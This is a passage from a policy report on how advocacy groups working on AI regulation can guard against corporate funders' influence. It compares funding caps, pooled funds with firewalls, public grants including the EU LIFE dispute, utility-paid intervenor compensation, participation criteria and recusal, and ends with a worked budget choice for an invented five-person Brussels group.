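A group can instead take company money up to a limit. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank that works on AI, accepts no "primary funding" from governments or corporations, according to its *Funding principles*. The policy doesn't define "primary", which could mean more than half of CFG's income or just the largest single source. An official therefore could not tell whether CFG had broken the rule if one company provided 30% of its income.

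CFG has another protection that may matter more. Two foundations gave it enough money to cover its baseline costs for five years, so a donor to one programme cannot threaten the whole organisation by leaving. Other groups could copy this by paying permanent staff only from long-term funding and using company grants for work they could stop if the grants ended.

A percentage would be clearer than "primary", but a limit on each company's share would not protect a group like Hiring Watch, whose six funders want the same thing. A limit on their combined share would work better, but someone would then have to judge what each funder wants, which can change from one bill to the next.

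A limit also has to cover in-kind support, or a company that has reached it can lend an engineer instead of giving more money. Hennessy and colleagues discuss combining low limits with unrestricted grants, but point out that these grants can also create bias. A limit necessarily reduces dependence, but there is little evidence on whether it changes what groups say.

### Pooling money behind a firewall

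In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and the fund makes the grants. A firewall is a set of rules that keeps donors out of decisions about who gets the money and what the recipients conclude.

The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations for groups that work on AI policy. Its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the fund raised €10 million in 18 months and has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to organisations in 27 countries. Pooling gives some protection to a grantee that annoys one foundation, because that foundation cannot cancel the grant by itself.

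The donors still have a say. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Our funding partners*, the partners make up the fund's Steering Committee. Granted AI, a grants directory, adds that they can join working groups that select grantees. The fund therefore protects a group from the influence of a single donor better than from that of the donors as a whole. The donors also share an outlook. The fund wants to "redirect" AI and criticises the power of large technology companies, so it probably wouldn't support a group that thought AI was developing well without new rules.

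The European AI & Society Fund's *About us* describes its aim as a community of groups that is coordinated and independently funded. Coordination helps small groups divide up the work, but it also means an official learns less when they agree.

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that funds research on air pollution, takes company money but has a stronger firewall. Its *HEI Sponsors* says the institute typically receives balanced funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry. The EPA regulates the carmakers, so each side has a reason to object if the other gains control. One committee of outside scientists chooses and oversees the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results.

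In the 1990s, the institute took on a difficult reanalysis of two large studies, one by Harvard researchers and one by the American Cancer Society, that had linked fine particles in the air to early death. Inside Climate News reports that groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries tried to discredit the studies. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* describes how a team led by Daniel Krewski first checked a sample of the original data and recalculated the results, then tested whether the results held up under other statistical models. In the Harvard data, the team found a discrepancy in the date of death for only two of 250 people. The reanalysis affirmed the original findings, which had helped to justify American limits on fine particles.

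Carmakers had therefore helped pay for work that strengthened the case for cleaner air. This result, which went against a funder's interest, is good evidence that a firewall can work when a lot of money is at stake. But one result cannot show how the institute usually behaves, or whether the balance of funders or the separate committees was responsible.

The balance can also slip. Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives these figures for years ending in June:

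| Source of money | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |

The EPA's total rose from $6.7 million to $7.4 million and stayed above the industry's. But if all the industry money went to the air pollution programme, the industry's share of that programme's funding from these two sources rose from 55% to 70%. Some of the industry money may have paid for other work, which would make the true share lower. The EPA still supports the institute, as HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists a grant towards its plan for 2025 to 2030. Anyone copying this model for AI should require balance in each programme, because an institute's overall total can hide a shift in its most sensitive work.

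Mixing public and company money does not create balance by itself. The Irish platform IPPOSI, which brings together patient groups, scientists and companies, gets two-thirds of its money from industry and the rest from public sources. Hennessy and colleagues worry that public money can make an industry-funded agenda look more legitimate.

### Paying groups with public money

German law requires statutory health insurers to support patients' self-help groups, their associations and local contact offices. The law set the total at €1.05 per insured person for 2016 and tied later changes to average earnings. Since 2020, at least 70% of the money has had to go through funds that the insurers run jointly, which makes a group less dependent on any one insurer.

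Because the law fixes the total, nobody can reduce it in response to a critical report. But the insurers still choose the recipients and also pay for medicines, so a self-help group might feel freer to criticise a drug company than to demand that insurers cover an expensive drug. German groups can also still take drug company money, although the guaranteed public budget lowers their need for it.

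The EU uses public money to get consumers represented in technical standards work. Its 2012 regulation on standards allows it to finance a European consumer body that is nonprofit, independent of industry, and mandated by national consumer organisations in at least two-thirds of member states. ANEC, which has this role, uses the money to send experts to committees where companies can easily afford to send their own staff. This matters for the AI Act's standards too. Although the funding gives consumers a voice at CEN and CENELEC, ANEC cannot vote on standards there.

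The usual objection to public funding is that it makes groups depend on governments. *The circle of LIFE* (Franco García, 2026), a master's thesis on EU grants, cites a study by Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire which found that nonprofits with a larger share of government money generally spent less on lobbying. The funding may not be the cause, since governments may prefer to fund groups that deliver services and seldom lobby. The same study suggested that EU money might have a different effect, because the European Commission needs groups' help to carry out its policies.

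### The dispute over EU grants to environmental groups

A dispute that became public in January 2025 has tested this objection. The EU's LIFE programme funds environmental and climate work, partly through operating grants that support nonprofits' general running costs. Franco García puts these grants at about €15.5 million a year. Over seven years, that is about 2% of LIFE's €5.4 billion budget for 2021 to 2027. Franco García's thesis gives 0.3% because it divides one year of grants by the seven-year budget.

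The conservative European People's Party accuses the Commission of using the grants to have groups lobby members of the European Parliament for the Commission's own environmental laws. In a debate in January 2025, Monika Hohlmeier, a party member, presented grant agreements that whistleblowers had supplied. Commissioner Piotr Serafin conceded that it had been "inappropriate" for some departments to sign agreements that obliged groups to lobby members of Parliament, but maintained that nobody had broken any rules. The Commission had already issued guidance in May 2024 telling its departments to stop. Eunews notes that it did so only after the EU's auditors had begun to examine the grants.

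Euronews (2025) reported that a motion against the Commission over the grants failed by one vote in the spring. Agence Europe's *European Commission confirms existence of inappropriate lobbying activities through LIFE programme* quotes Peter Liese, the party's environment spokesperson, as saying that "some Commission officials and NGOs made mistakes". He also welcomed the steps already taken.

The European Court of Auditors' report of 7 April 2025 covered far more than LIFE. *EU Money Granted to NGOs Still Not Transparent* (Wahl, 2025) puts total EU funding at €7.4 billion for more than 12,000 organisations between 2021 and 2023, though the auditors doubted the figures were fully reliable. According to Delano's *Over €7bn granted to NGOs without any real transparency*, the auditors' sample contained two LIFE operating grants that included advocacy with policymakers. The law did not require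 anyone to disclose this advocacy, but the auditors thought such a sensitive use of EU money called for more openness. Laima Andrikienė, who led the audit, told Euronews that the rules allowed the groups to lobby and that any change was up to legislators.

Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2025), in *ECA Report*, a response from the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, took the audit as proof that there was no scandal. That is fair with regard to misuse of money. But the Commission had signed agreements that included lobbying for policies it wanted, which is a real weakness of public funding and resembles a company paying friendly groups to comment. The environmental groups probably supported those policies anyway, so the agreements are better evidence that the Commission chose groups that agreed with it than that it changed their positions.

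The opposite danger is that politicians punish groups they dislike. Franco García concludes that the campaign was mainly political, partly because it singled out environmental groups and grew stronger after the auditors found no breach of the transparency rules. Franco García based the thesis on public records and four interviews, and acknowledges that the interviews over-represent the nonprofits' side.

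Parliament later created a working group to examine nonprofits' funding. The leader of the liberal Renew group called it a "witch-hunt". The European Environmental Bureau's (EEB) *European Parliament Defends Democracy Again* says that mainstream parties have largely boycotted the working group and that it extended its own mandate. The EEB receives a LIFE grant and is a party to the dispute, but European Movement Ireland's *Civic space under attack in the European Parliament* also reports that majorities in 2025 and 2026 rejected amendments casting suspicion on nonprofits.

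The grants have continued so far. The European Commission's *LIFE Specific Operating Grant Agreements* (2026), the call for applications published in May, offers €14.5 million, about 6% less than the usual annual amount. Their future after 2027 is less certain because the Commission has proposed folding LIFE into a larger competitiveness fund. In April 2026, Parliament's Budget Committee asked for €3 billion and €2.4 billion to be set aside for LIFE in two parts of the next budget, according to EEB's *EU lawmakers support the future of LIFE, the EU’s longest-running environmental fund* (2026). The total equals LIFE's current €5.4 billion, before inflation.

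The 2026 rules leave groups free to lobby. Groups may not list specific activities aimed at EU institutions in their work plans, but they can still choose to approach those institutions, and they alone are responsible for what they say. This makes it harder for the Commission to order lobbying, but the plans will also show less of the advocacy that the auditors wanted to see.

The financial terms do little to limit dependence. A grant can cover 70% of a group's eligible costs, up to €700,000 a year. A successful applicant signs a partnership agreement for 2027 and 2028, but the agreement doesn't entitle it to a grant, which it must win separately each year. It therefore has the same reason to worry about renewal as Fair Shortlist does.

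The dispute confirms that public money exposes groups to changes in the political majority, but not that the pressure has changed what they say. A researcher could test whether it has by comparing the consultation responses of LIFE grantees before and after January 2025 with those of similar groups without grants. For AI, a government that wanted to protect critical groups could set total funding by a formula, as Germany does, award multi-year grants, and keep grant decisions away from the department whose proposals the groups comment on.

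### Making companies pay without letting them choose

California can require utilities to fund consumer groups' participation in regulatory cases without letting the utilities choose the groups. A consumer group that takes part in a case before the state's Public Utilities Commission, for example over electricity prices, can ask the commission to order the utility to pay the group's costs. The group must show that taking part would otherwise be a significant financial hardship. It must also have made a "substantial contribution", meaning the commission adopted at least part of its factual claims, legal arguments or recommendations. The commission sets the amount, and the utility recovers it from customers through their bills.

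The utility cannot reward a friendly group or cut off a critic's funding. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, has relied on such awards for many years while opposing utilities' requests for higher prices.

A group gets paid only after the commission decides the case, which can take years, so it needs savings or another funder in the meantime. In 2013 the California State Auditor found that the commission generally followed the law in making awards but often missed its deadline for deciding claims. The substantial contribution test can also discourage a group from arguing for something the commission is unlikely to accept. Fair Shortlist might recover its costs for proposing a small change to an audit rule and get nothing for arguing that employers should not use screening software at all. Partial payment in advance would help groups get through the wait, and payment for relevant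 new evidence, whether or not the authority agreed with the conclusion, would help groups make arguments that the authority may reject.

An earmarked tax on the industry could have a similar effect outside formal cases. Hennessy and colleagues suggest considering one for drug companies, but note the criticism that such taxes can distract from regulation that would prevent harm. A tax on AI companies would also need an independent body to distribute the money, or the dispute over who chooses the recipients would continue under the tax.

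### Deciding who may take part

An authority that cannot change how groups get their money can still set conditions for working with them. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, has published criteria for the patient groups it involves in its work. Among other things, a group must have a governing body that answers to its members and must disclose its funders and how much each gave.

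These criteria can keep out an organisation with no real members, but they do not exclude company money. A stricter rule might have excluded six of the 11 eligible groups in the European survey.

Under a framework its member states adopted in 2016, the World Health Organization (WHO) can treat a nonprofit as part of the private sector if companies influence it strongly enough through money, a role in its decisions or other means. If the nonprofit's decisions remain independent, the WHO can still deal with it as a nonprofit but apply some of the restrictions meant for companies, such as refusing its money for work on health standards.

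This approach would suit AI consultations. An authority using it could have classed the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition as part of OpenAI while still hearing its member groups separately. The approach requires staff with time to examine who appoints a group's board and who can overrule it. A nonprofit can also meet the test when it joins and lose its independence later, so the authority has to repeat the check.

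Recusal requires a sitting member with a conflict to leave the discussion, the vote or both. It works only if someone enforces it, and NICE's committees let everyone who declared an interest at a meeting stay. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, lets scientists with conflicts attend as "invited specialists" when it needs their knowledge. They can answer questions but cannot take part in the final evaluation of whether something causes cancer.

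Recusal also has the best evidence of any safeguard about its effect on decisions. In a 2006 study in the medical journal JAMA, Peter Lurie and colleagues recalculated votes at meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees without the members who had conflicts. Excluding those members would often have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but it would not have changed the outcome of any meeting studied. Recusal may still be useful, because a conflicted member may also persuade others during the discussion, and recalculating the vote cannot remove that effect. One or two votes could also matter more on a small panel deciding a close question about AI.

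Many of the people who understand advanced AI systems best have worked for the companies or depend on money from AI fortunes, so excluding all of them from a panel on advanced AI could leave too few experts. The panel would keep most of their knowledge if it let them explain the technology and then had them leave before it agreed on its conclusions.

### A worked choice for a five-person group

Test First, an invented group in Brussels, campaigns for compulsory outside testing of the most advanced AI models. It has five staff, an income of €500,000 and savings of €100,000. A foundation ends a €150,000 grant that provided 30% of the group's income and paid for two of its staff. An AI company that opposes compulsory testing offers to give the same amount every year, with no conditions on how the group spends it.

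| Option | Cost | Independence | What the group may still say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the company's annual grant | No posts lost | 30% of income depends on a company that opposes its main aim | Anything on paper, but criticism could cost two jobs at each renewal |
| Take three years' money in advance | No posts lost for three years | The company cannot withdraw, though the group may hope for another grant | Anything, with less pressure until the third year |
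| Take company money up to 10% of income | About one and a half posts | Losing the grant would hurt but not threaten the group | Anything, if it can accept losing about €39,000 |
| Apply to a pooled fund | Staff time, and savings while it waits | No single donor can withdraw the grant, but the donors share an outlook | Anything, though it may lose support if it rejects the fund's aims |
| Apply for a public grant | Staff time, and perhaps a share of the costs | Depends on a government and its majority | Its own views, though on LIFE's terms its work plan could not list lobbying of EU institutions |
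| Refuse and shrink | Two posts | No new dependence | Anything, on fewer proposals |

Under the 10% option, Test First could take a company grant of at most about €38,900, which would leave a gap of about €111,000. It has only €350,000 left, so a €50,000 grant would be 12.5% of its new income and exceed the limit.

The best choice for Test First is probably to decline the company's annual grant and draw on its savings while it looks for other funding. Keeping all five posts would cost €12,500 a month more than the group receives, so the savings would last eight months, which may be too short to get a decision from a pooled fund or a public programme. If the group instead kept everyone for four months and then cut one post, it would use €50,000 of its savings in those four months and €6,250 a month afterwards, so the savings would last a year. If no grant came by then, it would have to cut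 a second post.

Under this plan, Test First may lose one of its five staff, whose job the company would have paid for, and it will probably answer fewer consultations. But officials value the group because it can argue for compulsory testing without worrying about a company's reaction. The annual grant would let it keep all five staff, but its most important comments, those supporting compulsory testing, would become the riskiest to send.

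The answer would change if the group could not survive without the money, or if the company had no stake in its work. The three-year offer is much better than the annual one. If Test First accepted it, it should publish the contract, make sure the company cannot see drafts or demand repayment, and have its board rule out another grant from the same company. Without that last promise, the worry about renewal would return in the third year.

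Before deciding, Test First could ask the company to give the €150,000 to a pooled fund with no say over who receives it. The company might refuse for an innocent reason, such as admiring Test First's work. If it agreed, groups working on AI would receive the same amount, and none would be indebted to a company that opposes compulsory testing.
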